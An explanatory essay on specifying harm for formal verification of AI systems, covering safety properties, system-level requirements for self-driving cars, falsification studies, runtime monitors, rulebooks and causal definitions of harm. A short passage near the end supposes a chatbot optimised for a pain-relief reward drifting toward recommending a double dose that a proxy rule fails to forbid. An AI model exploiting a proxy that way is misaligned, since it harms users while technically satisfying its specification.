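# What formal verification researchers say about specifying AI harm

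## What a proof of safety needs, and why AI makes it hard to state

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a precisely stated requirement. It is part of formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify, design and check hardware, software and other engineered systems. Chip designers use formal verification routinely, and software engineers have found bugs and security holes with it. Since about 2016, some formal-methods researchers have tried to extend it to systems built on machine learning, such as cars that detect pedestrians in camera images. But a proof can rule out only harms that someone has first stated mathematically, and it is often unclear how to do that for a learned system in an open environment.

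A verification problem has three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and a property (Φ, or phi). The property is the formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The verifier, itself a program, tries to determine whether S satisfies Φ in E. If S violates Φ, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, which is a step-by-step run of the system showing the violation. If S satisfies Φ, some verifiers also return a proof that other people can check.

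For a car with automatic emergency braking, S covers the camera, the neural network that looks for obstacles in its images, the controller that works the brakes, and the mechanics of the car. E covers the road, other traffic, pedestrians and the driver. Φ might require the car to stay at least two metres from everything else on the road while it is moving. In one possible counterexample, a cyclist comes out from behind a van and the network misses her for half a second, so the car comes within 1.4 metres of her.

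A proof is attractive because it covers every run that S and E allow, including those no tester thought of, whereas testing covers only the runs that took place. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car that completes a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One may infer that the car probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers might start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

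A proof still has this kind of dependence, but moves it into E, where people can at least read it. If E omits black ice, the theorem remains true even though a real car can slide on black ice. Similarly, if Φ doesn't mention passenger injuries, a car that keeps its two metres by braking hard enough to injure its passengers still satisfies Φ. The verifier has made no mistake in either case. The second case illustrates the specification gap, the difference between the requirement that engineers wrote and the one they meant. Further proofs cannot close this gap because every proof takes Φ as given.

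The standard defence for E is to make the model deliberately too generous, so that it includes every behaviour that can really occur and some that cannot. Whatever engineers prove about such a conservative over-approximation also holds in reality. This works for a device driver, which interacts with its surroundings through a well-defined interface. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) argue in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that it works badly for traffic. If the other cars may do anything at all, one of them can always ram the car under test, and the verifier reports many crashes that no design could prevent.

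### Two meanings of "safety"

In formal methods, a "safety property" is a requirement that some "bad thing" never happen. The term has less to do with harm than a newcomer would expect. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the idea in 1977 together with its counterpart, liveness, the requirement that some "good thing" eventually happen.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make this exact. A run σ is an infinite sequence of states, and a property P is a set of runs, the acceptable ones. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. Then P is a safety property if every run σ outside P meets this condition:

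there is some i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every continuation β.

So a violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair it. Lamport (2019) puts this more plainly in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, writing that when a run violates a safety property, one can point to the place where it does so. "The variable x eventually equals 3" fails this test because x may still become 3 later, however long it has had other values. Only the whole infinite run could show that it never does.

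The definition of a safety property does not refer to anyone getting hurt. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is first-come-first-served, where the "bad thing" is answering a later request before an earlier one. Conversely, some grave harms do not violate any safety property. For example, the requirement that every emergency call eventually gets an ambulance is a liveness property. An observer can never declare it broken, because the ambulance might still come. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes it a safety property, but somebody has to choose the deadline. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two kinds together cover every requirement on single runs. They also thought it naive to hope to prove that their definitions were the right ones, since nobody has a well-defined concept of a good or a bad thing.

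Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers should prove AI systems safe relative to a mathematical model of the world. They explain in a footnote that they use "safety" as AI researchers do, to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, rather than in the strict formal-methods sense. They need the wider sense for their example requirement, that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise.

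### Why learned systems resist specification

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, first made their argument in a July 2016 white paper for a workshop on AI safety and control at Carnegie Mellon University. They revised it in 2017 and 2020 and expanded it into an article in 2022. They name five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the formal specification, modelling systems that learn, building computational engines that can handle the scale, and designing systems that are correct by construction.

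Seshia and colleagues expanded their treatment of specification between the 2017 revision and the 2022 version of their paper. In 2017 they gave the challenge three short paragraphs, with a few questions about a module that tells humans from other objects. Later in that version they concluded that a formal specification for a learned component is difficult to write, and perhaps impossible where the task amounts to some form of the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether people can tell its answers from a human's. In 2022 they dropped the Turing test from this discussion and wrote that defining each type of road user and object is "extremely difficult, if not impossible." They added that this holds for any implementation of the task, with or without deep learning. They also presented two further difficulties as separate challenges. One is the mismatch between yes-or-no requirements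 and rewards, which they had raised in 2017 only while proposing remedies. The other is the habit of letting data stand in for a specification, which was absent from the 2017 discussion of specification.

Perception is the clearest example of a task that is hard to define. The specification for a sorting program is short: the output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. A network that finds pedestrians might take as input a colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels, which is 1.8 million numbers. Its specification would have to identify exactly which combinations of those numbers show a pedestrian. It should include a child in a dragon costume and a man half hidden behind a bus, but exclude a life-size figure on an advertisement. Nobody knows how to write that definition in logic, and anyone who could would hardly need to train a network. In slides on the subject, Seshia asks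 how one would specify "a car". The only definition available is that a pedestrian is whatever competent people call a pedestrian, so the comparison with the Turing test was fair.

Verifiers can prove narrower things about a network, for instance that slight noise in a given picture will not change its label. Such a proof covers only stability near pictures that somebody has already labelled. Some researchers think it is arguably more useful to vary the colour of cars in a picture or the time of day than to disturb a few arbitrary pixels.

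Formal methods researchers and machine-learning engineers can both write down what they want, but they do it in different forms. In formal methods, a run traditionally either satisfies the requirement Φ or breaks it. Machine-learning engineers instead use a cost or reward, a number that training minimises or maximises. Suppose a designer gives a car one point per metre travelled and takes away a thousand per collision. A car that crashes once and gains 1,001 metres by it comes out one point ahead. A ban on collisions would rule out that trade, but it would treat a near miss the same as a wide berth. Bans can also conflict, as when the car can avoid a child only by crossing a solid line, and a yes-or-no requirement doesn't help the car choose between them. Seshia and his co-authors want formalisms that combine the two styles, because yes-or-no requirements are easier to put together and numerical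 ones are easier to optimise.

Often, though, there is no written requirement, and the only statement of what the network should do is a set of labelled pictures. The labels give the right answer for a finite list of inputs, whereas a formal specification defines correct behaviour for every possible input. Strictly speaking, the network has no requirement to violate on a picture outside the list. The paper sees the most trouble where the data is scarce, biased or produced by non-experts. It suggests specification mining, which uses algorithms to infer a requirement from examples, and adds that the result often need not be exact, or even readable by people. That seems right for testing a component but less suitable for ruling out harm, because a requirement inferred from data inherits the data's gaps, and people cannot compare an unreadable requirement with what they meant.

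All this comes from researchers who write mostly about vehicles and aircraft, and who acknowledge that such autonomous systems have shaped their views. This focus makes their task easier, because the harm that matters most on the road is a collision, and distance is a decent, measurable proxy for it. A chatbot that gives medical advice has no obvious equivalent. The researchers do not define harm. The 2022 version includes a list of properties that people want from AI systems, taken from the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, but the list covers robustness, fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency, and does not mention harm.

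### Ordinary software has the problem too

Seshia and colleagues remark that good formal specifications are hard to find even in fields where verification has succeeded. A textbook example is the requirement that a grant eventually follow every request. A system in which nobody can ever send a request satisfies this requirement, so the verifier accepts it, but the proof doesn't show that the system would grant a request if one were sent. Verification researchers call this vacuous satisfaction and have developed checks for it.

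In September 2025, researchers in formal methods and software engineering spent a week discussing specifications at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. In their report, *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues), the organisers write that the field understands little about what makes a specification correct, or how to check that it matches its user's intent. The participants could not agree on what "specification" means. Some used the word only for a description of expected behaviour, while others would apply it to nearly anything, including program code. The group gave up on a definition and agreed to discuss the properties a specification may have, such as being readable or open to analysis.

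Several of the talks show how much work it takes to write and check a specification. Pamela Zave of Princeton reported that 62% of the code in her formal model of network architecture is there only for validation, which means checking the model against the real thing. The working group on quality, which included Zave, found that universities teach too little validation and that the field has no shared standard for a good specification. Specifications are also hard to read. Shahar Maoz of Tel Aviv University described an experiment with 181 participants and 59 logical formulas, in which fewer negations and fewer operators made formulas easier to understand.

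The participants had further worries about AI. One working group asked what would count as a bug in a system built for vague problems. Another, Chechik and colleagues report, compared three styles of development. In the style for AI components, developers assume that nobody can specify the behaviour fully, rely on lists of examples instead, and accept the component as a black box. Seshia and his co-authors had treated the use of data in place of a specification as a problem to solve, but three years later specialists listed it as an available way to work.

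Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia proposed a compromise in which engineers describe in ordinary language the situations a requirement covers, and a generative model produces realistic sensor inputs that fit the description with high probability. The engineers can then check the system's responses to those inputs against a formal condition. This yields good tests, but it doesn't show that the condition holds for every possible input, which was the reason for wanting a proof.

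It is also unclear whether language models can take over writing specifications. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed gave people and AI agents the same task of designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. In his preliminary results, the agents wrote well-formed documents but committed to details too early and let errors of meaning accumulate. He calls these documents "specifictions". The agents were from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. He also doubts that informal requirements contain the information a formal specification needs, a problem that depends less on the model. Where that information is missing, translating the requirements cannot supply it, so somebody has to decide what the specification should say.

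Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University asked the seminar what one would verify about ChatGPT if verifying it were possible. The proof would have a known form, showing that the network maps every input in a chosen set to an output in a permitted set. The open problem is which sets to choose. Johnson suggests starting with OLMo 2 1B, a small and fully open language model. Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University was more hopeful about machines that do a physical job. Their learned parts have what she called "a missing spec", but engineers often know the distance at which a car is in danger of hitting something, or the dose at which a drug becomes dangerous. Chechik and colleagues record that she considers such cases the best suited to formal verification. She demonstrated a safety proof for a simple car controlled by a neural network that has imperfect information.

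## Specifying the whole system instead of its learned parts

Seshia and colleagues' main remedy is to specify the whole car, or at least a part of it that engineers can specify precisely, instead of writing an exact specification for its neural network. When a problem is too hard, they write, perhaps one should change the problem. Engineers can measure how far a car is from whatever is in front of it, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. A system-level specification concerns only what the car does on the road, so it would be the same for a car that had radar and no neural network.

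### From the car to the detector

For the car with automatic emergency braking, the requirement is to keep at least a distance d from every object while moving. Engineers can write this in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time. Its operator G ("globally", or "always") means that a condition holds at every moment of a run, and F ("finally", or "eventually") means that it holds at some moment. The requirement needs only G:

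G (moving → dist ≥ d)

The arrow means "implies", so the formula demands nothing of a parked car.

A run either satisfies this formula or violates it, but some temporal logics also give each run a robustness value, positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. For a distance requirement, *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) defines this value as the smallest margin, dist − d, at any moment in the run.

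Suppose d is 5 metres and a van has broken down in the car's lane. The car approaches at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as its detector reports the van. The detector reports the van at a distance of 34 metres in one run and 27 metres in another.

| Time since the report | Distance (report at 34 m) | Margin | Distance (report at 27 m) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 34 m | +29 m | 27 m | +22 m |
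| 1 s | 18 m | +13 m | 11 m | +6 m |
| 2 s | 10 m | +5 m | 3 m | −2 m |
| 2.5 s (car stops) | 9 m | +4 m | 2 m | −3 m |

The robustness values are +4 and −3 metres. A program that searches for violations can use such values by trying conditions that lower them until one falls below zero. A result of only "satisfied" or "violated" wouldn't show whether the search was getting closer.

The same arithmetic gives a requirement for the detector. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop, which here is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. With the 5 metres of clearance, and ignoring reaction time, the detector must report any object in the car's path by the time it is 30 metres away. This component-level specification doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. The detector may mistake a cyclist for a postbox as long as it reports an object in time. Testers can also tell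 which misses matter, since missing an object at 80 metres does no damage if the detector finds it by 30.

The required distance depends on the assumptions behind it. A reaction time of half a second adds 10 metres, and a wet road that halves the braking rate adds another 25. A detector that always reports an obstacle also meets the requirement, but the car then never moves. Engineers therefore need a second requirement, for instance that the car eventually arrive or that false alarms stay rare. Some of the perception problem also remains, because engineers still have to decide what counts as an object. A car should not brake hard for a drifting plastic bag, for example.

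### Distance as a proxy for harm

A car can keep the required distance and still hurt people. Suppose it pulls out six metres in front of a motorcyclist, who swerves to avoid it and goes off the road. The gap never falls below six metres and the requirement is five, so the run satisfies the requirement with a robustness value of +1. Distance is a proxy, a measurable quantity that engineers specify in place of the harm they want to prevent. A car can also violate the requirement without harming anyone, as the car that stopped two metres from the van did.

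One partial answer is to use many rules and rank them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how they did this for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. A rule r gives every possible outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if the outcome complies fully and grows with the violation. An outcome here includes the paths of all the other road users as well as the car's own. A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

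for every rule on which x does worse than y, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better.

If the ranking is complete, the car compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. No amount of progress can then make up for a collision, although enough progress could under a reward that adds the two together. The car may also cross a double solid line to avoid an obstacle, because the collision rule ranks above the line rule.

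Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to what a car should do when it has to break a rule. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy that the crash transfers to human bodies. This energy is a much closer measure of harm than distance is, and a car designed to minimize it would keep braking even when it can no longer avoid the crash.

The choice of ranking matters a great deal. In one experiment, they made the planning software believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it was bound to hit one of them. When the rulebook scored all collisions by the car's speed at impact, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's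 fault as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed into the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side.

Censi and colleagues want public debate and regulation, rather than engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability. Their cars used about 15 rules, but they estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

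A rulebook helps when rules conflict, but it covers only the harms that somebody has thought to include. A rule could count the motorcyclist's crash, since outcomes include the paths of other road users. But the rule would have to separate crashes that the car caused from those that would have happened anyway, which is much harder to formalise than a distance.

### Assumptions about an open environment

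The 30-metre figure also assumes that the van stays where it is. No detector can help if another driver cuts in ten metres ahead and brakes hard, and a traffic model that allows every behaviour includes such a driver.

Seshia's slides pair three kinds of ignorance with three methods. When engineers know what is in the scene but not exact values, such as speeds and positions, they can use probabilities. When they don't know how others will behave, they can learn models from data, for instance from people in driving simulators. For the hardest case, when they don't even know which agents and objects will be there, Seshia proposes introspective environment modelling. Engineers analyse what the system requires of its environment instead of trying to list what the environment might do. An algorithm examines S and looks for an assumption A about the environment sufficient to guarantee Φ. During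 operation, a runtime monitor checks whether A still holds and triggers a fallback if it doesn't.

Ideally A is the weakest assumption that suffices, because a stronger one will cause false alarms. But the car must also be able to check A quickly with its own sensors, and a human operator may need to understand it. Seshia and colleagues accept that engineers may have to settle for a stronger assumption that is easier to check and understand.

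For the braking car, A might be that the road is visibly clear for v²/16 + 5 metres ahead and that nothing enters this stretch from the side. If a bend hides everything beyond 12 metres, the monitor detects that A fails at 20 m/s, and the car slows to about 10.6 m/s, the highest speed at which 12 metres is enough. The second condition is harder to monitor because the monitor can detect a violation only after, say, a cyclist has entered the stretch, and by then it may be too late for any fallback.

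Researchers have partly automated the search for assumptions. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) describes an algorithm that takes a requirement on a system's outputs and searches for conditions on the inputs that guarantee the requirement. The algorithm tries short formulas first, so that people can read the result. Briand and Isasi Parache (2021), in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, report that on an industrial model their method learned assumptions close enough to the engineers' own to be of practical value. They also found a trade-off between making assumptions sound, meaning that they guarantee the requirement, and making them informative.

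*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the idea to perception and automates the kind of derivation that gave the 30 metres. The method separates the system's conventional parts from the sensor and neural network. It first checks that the conventional parts meet the requirement when perception is perfect, then computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which they still meet it. Proving that the network always satisfies this assumption is infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody has a good mathematical model of the sensor and its surroundings. Instead, a monitor checks the outputs against the assumption during operation, and engineers use the assumption to derive narrower specifications for training and testing the network.

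Seshia and his co-authors hold that proofs will never cover every environment, because many AI systems work in places that nobody can specify in advance. In 2017 they already wrote that designing a driving system to be correct from the start would be difficult, if not impossible. They therefore combine proofs at design time with checks during operation. One model is the Simplex method, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simpler, formally verified backup.

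Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose a similar design but trust the learned parts less. In their field, dependable systems engineering, assurance for a component is based on knowing how it works. Nobody knows how a large neural network works, so Bloomfield and Rushby would treat it as an untrusted black box and surround it with guards that check its behaviour from outside. Seshia and colleagues also use monitors and backups, but they still hope to specify, analyse and improve the network itself.

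The weak point of both designs is that a guard for a car has to detect what is on the road, which is hard without machine learning. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model built by learned perception. This is a serious problem for the distance requirement, because the car measures the distance with its own sensors. If the monitor relies on the same network as the brakes, neither will detect a cyclist whom the network misses. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest guards that use different AI from the main system, which makes it less likely that both fail at once but doesn't yield a proof.

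### Two tests of the method

In 2020, Daniel Fremont, Seshia and others published two studies that applied the method to real software. Both used Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes and scenarios with probabilities, and VerifAI, a toolkit that generates tests from such descriptions. VerifAI runs each test in a simulator, computes its robustness value and stores the violations for analysis. This process, called falsification, can find violations but cannot prove that there are none, so neither study verified anything in the strict sense.

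In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether failures in simulation carry over to a real car, using a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The requirement was G (dist > 2.5 m), meaning that the centre of the car must always be more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so the requirement allowed for little clearance in front of the car.

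VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations that varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. About 2% violated the requirement. The researchers chose two cases that had failed in simulation and five that had passed, and tested them in a total of 23 runs on a track in California with a pedestrian dummy. In the cases that had failed in simulation, 5 of 8 track runs violated the requirement, and in one of those 5 the car hit the dummy. In the cases that had passed, 14 of 15 track runs were safe.

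So the simulator was good at finding dangerous situations, although eight runs are very few. Even if the runs are treated as independent, the 62.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 90%. Individual simulated runs also matched their track runs poorly. In one case, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

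The results also show how a proxy can mislead. The run with the collision had a robustness value of −0.44 metres, but two runs without a collision scored −0.56 and −0.92, so ranking the runs from worst to best by this value would put the only crash third. A car is longer than it is wide, so a pedestrian beside it can be close to its centre without touching it. Fremont and colleagues planned to measure from surface to surface in future, which would fix this particular error.

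They attributed one of the six violations, the collision, to perception, because Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. The other four came from planning, where the software switched between yielding and overtaking. A perfect pedestrian detector would probably have prevented only one of the six, which is a good reason to specify the whole car.

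The second study concerned TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image, and a conventional controller steers. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) let the aircraft start up to 8 metres from the centreline, so they weakened the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay there.

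In more than 4,000 simulated runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. It did badly in the early morning and at intersections with other runways. Surprisingly, it also did badly on clear afternoons, when the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, and this problem disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. They then reran all the failures with the true position in place of the network's estimates. Every run passed, so here, unlike in the car, the network's errors caused all the failures.

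Retraining on images from a wide range of conditions, with extra weight on the start of the runway and the crossing, raised the success rate to 86% and cut runway departures to 0.5%. But this version did worse on the rest of the runway than versions with more even training data. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment. The requirement was a cautious proxy for staying on the runway, since only about one in five of the original violations took the aircraft off it.

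### Work since 2025

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) continues this kind of testing with a tool for testing self-driving cars in simulation, which combines logic programming and motion planning with runtime monitoring. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that how well the system-level approach applies beyond vehicles depends on whether the system has a specific purpose. If it does, engineers can identify its hazards and work out how dependable it has to be. For a general-purpose language model that acts on a computer, they write, correctness is hard to specify or check. Requiring a model to carry out tasks correctly would also not rule out harms that involve no failure, as when it does what a user asks and helps them make a biological weapon.

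In March 2026, 23 researchers from formal methods, AI, robotics and related fields discussed these problems at a four-day meeting in Shonan, Japan. The meeting's report, *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), describes a "persistent specification bottleneck", in which the main difficulty is often obtaining a complete and meaningful specification. It calls requirements such as "avoid collisions" far too weak for autonomous systems. Nine years earlier, Seshia and colleagues had written that a minimum-distance requirement should be straightforward to specify. Both can be right, because writing one formula is easier than writing a complete set.

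The participants also supported moving away from specifying components alone. Zheng and colleagues note that proofs of a network's robustness often don't match the system-level properties that practitioners care about. Fully verifying realistic perception software remains infeasible. The group favoured designs in which a neural network turns sensor data into an explicit symbolic description of the scene, and conventional software reasons from that description. Engineers can then check rules against the description and enforce a safety envelope (a set of limits the system must stay within) while the system runs. This gives partial guarantees even if perception is only probably correct.

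Participants at the meeting saw a role for language models in writing specifications. Zheng described work that uses the models to extract requirements from traffic rules and accident reports and turn them into driving tests. Accident reports are a promising source because they record harms that have already happened, so engineers don't have to imagine them. But the participants insisted that language models should not be trusted to judge correctness. They agreed on a staged agenda that starts with tasks whose results people can state formally, such as translating code, and with small "guardrail" models that filter the inputs or outputs of larger ones. The next stage is verified planners for physical systems, followed by verification of large models within a restricted domain.

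Ruzica Piskac of Yale University presented an approach for cases where legal or ethical considerations make a requirement hard to formalise beforehand. Her team's tool, SOID, lets investigators query a system's decision logic afterwards. They can ask, for example, whether a car would still have accelerated if another driver's turn signal had been off, and an automated solver works out the answer. The answers help them distinguish reasonable from reckless behaviour. This analysis comes too late to prevent the first accident, and people still have to decide what counts as reckless.

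## Attempts to define harm itself

A specification that counted the motorcyclist's crash against the car would need a definition of causing harm. Philosophers have proposed many definitions, but critics have found counterexamples to them. Ben Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, disagree and give a formal definition. They argue that autonomous systems need one because such systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Halpern, cite this work as a possible basis for requiring that an AI system never harm anyone.

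### The causal definition

The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations. A context sets the values of some variables, and each of the others has an equation that determines its value. One variable, O, is the outcome. A utility function u gives each outcome a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), usually from the point of view of the person affected. The model also includes a default utility d, roughly the utility that the person is entitled to expect.

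The simplest test of causation asks whether the outcome would have been different but for the action. This test fails when a second cause is waiting. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, but the heart attack still killed him. Halpern's account of causation handles this by holding some facts fixed, here the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Action x rather than x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

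- AC1: x and o both actually happened.
- AC2: for some set of variables W, if x′ had replaced x while W kept its actual values, the outcome would have been o′ instead of o.
- AC3: x has no superfluous parts, so no smaller part of it would satisfy AC1 and AC2.

Action x then harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- H2: for some alternative x′ and outcome o′, x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

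It *strictly* harms the person if it also meets a third:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have produced with nothing held fixed.

H1 separates harming someone from merely failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he isn't harmed, because he had no reason to expect them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters have reason to expect one, but not in much of Europe. These cases have the same causal structure and differ only in the default.

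Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is 8 seconds away. Bob's car steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the crash would have. The default is that Bob is unhurt, so d = 1.

| What the car does | What happens to Bob | Utility |
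|---|---|---|
| Steers into the fence (actual) | Injury | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | Worse injury in the crash | 0 |
| Does nothing, with "no crash" held fixed | No injury | 1 |
| Alerts Bob, if he is as good a driver as he says | No injury | 1 |

H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 holds because of the third row, where doing nothing leaves Bob unhurt with "no crash" held fixed, so the car harmed Bob. But H3 fails, since doing nothing would really have left him at 0, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. Adding that option to the model makes the harm strict. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle this dispute, but under their definition it depends on which options the model should include.

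Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, propose a rival definition and object that this definition is too permissive. In their view, causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. The fence example gives their objection some support, because the car counts as harmful only by comparison with an impossible drive in which it neither turned nor hit anything. A verifier would do better with strict harm, because if Φ banned all harm, the car would violate it whether it steered or did nothing.

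### Degrees, probabilities and groups

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts of harm. If x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and the harm of the action is the largest such value over all alternatives. Suppose a waiter expects a $20 tip, but Alice has only $5 in her wallet and leaves $1. The harm corresponds to the missing $4, because she could not have given the other $15.

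When the context is uncertain, one can calculate expected harm by multiplying the harm in each context by its probability and adding the results. The outcome depends heavily on the default. For example, suppose medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery would either cure her (1) or, with a probability of 2%, kill her (0). If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.49 for the medication and 0.01 for surgery. If she is used to her condition and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and surgery still has an expected harm of 0.01, so the recommendation reverses even though the medical facts are the same.

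The formula can also weight probabilities, since people often treat very small risks as zero or exaggerate them. In one example, driving at 80% of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, but most buyers want a car that drives at the limit. Giving these tiny probabilities zero weight makes the model match the buyers' preference. Such weighting may describe people well, but it seems dangerous in a safety specification because it leaves out the rare deaths a proof ought to cover.

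To measure harm to a population, Beckers and colleagues add up the harm to individuals and impose a penalty if some group's average harm exceeds the population's by a set margin. A policy that harms 1,000 people chosen at random then scores better than one that does the same harm to 1,000 people from one poor minority. Someone has to list the protected groups in advance and choose the margin and the penalty.

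The rival definitions can give quite different numbers for the same facts. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment, and find that Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative, and find that Treatment 1 harms 16% and Treatment 2 harms 20%. They object that when harm is measured against no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Both definitions favour Treatment 1, but a specification that allowed harm to at most 12% of patients would permit both treatments under the first definition and neither under the second.

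### What a verifier would still need

Before a verifier could apply the causal definition, people would have to supply a causal model, the utilities and a default. The verifier can check the distance requirement from the record of a run alone, but the harm test also requires equations for what would have happened otherwise. It would also have to apply the test in every context the environment model allows, not just to one accident after the fact. Even a single test can take time exponential in the number of variables, though Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because they expect most models to be small.

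That is plausible for a car and a fence, but much less so for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how to formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. For example, ibuprofen is fine for most people with a headache but can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease, and the user may not have mentioned having it. The causal model would need to cover the user's body, what the user does with the advice, and what they would have done without it.

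One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful. Engineers would then not have to model the user's kidneys, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network, which is hard when the network is a black box. The requirement would also permit any harmful advice that the chatbot wrongly believed was safe.

Finally, "harm" is vague, and people disagree about borderline cases even when they agree on the facts. Beckers and colleagues discuss a doctor who euthanises a patient in great pain. They trace disagreement over whether this is harm to different choices of default, and count it as a strength that their definition can express both views. This helps people see what they are arguing about, but a verifier needs a single value for the default, d, and the definition gives no general method for choosing it.

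### Proxies, learned predicates and conservative rules

Engineers can avoid defining harm by specifying a proxy, as they do with distance for cars. For a medical chatbot, they might require that no reply recommend more than the maximum dose on a product's label. But a reply could recommend a cold remedy and a painkiller that both contain paracetamol, each within its own limit, and the total could be an overdose.

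Optimisation makes such failures more likely. Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A proxy may track harm well in ordinary conversations but stop tracking it when a system searches for the best-scoring reply. Rewarding the chatbot for pain relief during training, for example, pushes it towards the double dose. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification for a strong optimiser may have to be very accurate. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which reduces the pressure to keep optimising the measure. That helps with a rule such as the dose limit, but the reward for pain relief still pushes the chatbot towards whatever the rule fails to forbid.

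A second substitute is to learn the concept from examples. Engineers can write a formula such as G ¬harmful(reply), meaning that no reply is ever harmful, and let a neural network decide what counts as "harmful". The logic is precise, but the proof shows only that the network never labels a reply harmful. The network has no specification, which brings back the problem that system-level requirements were meant to avoid.

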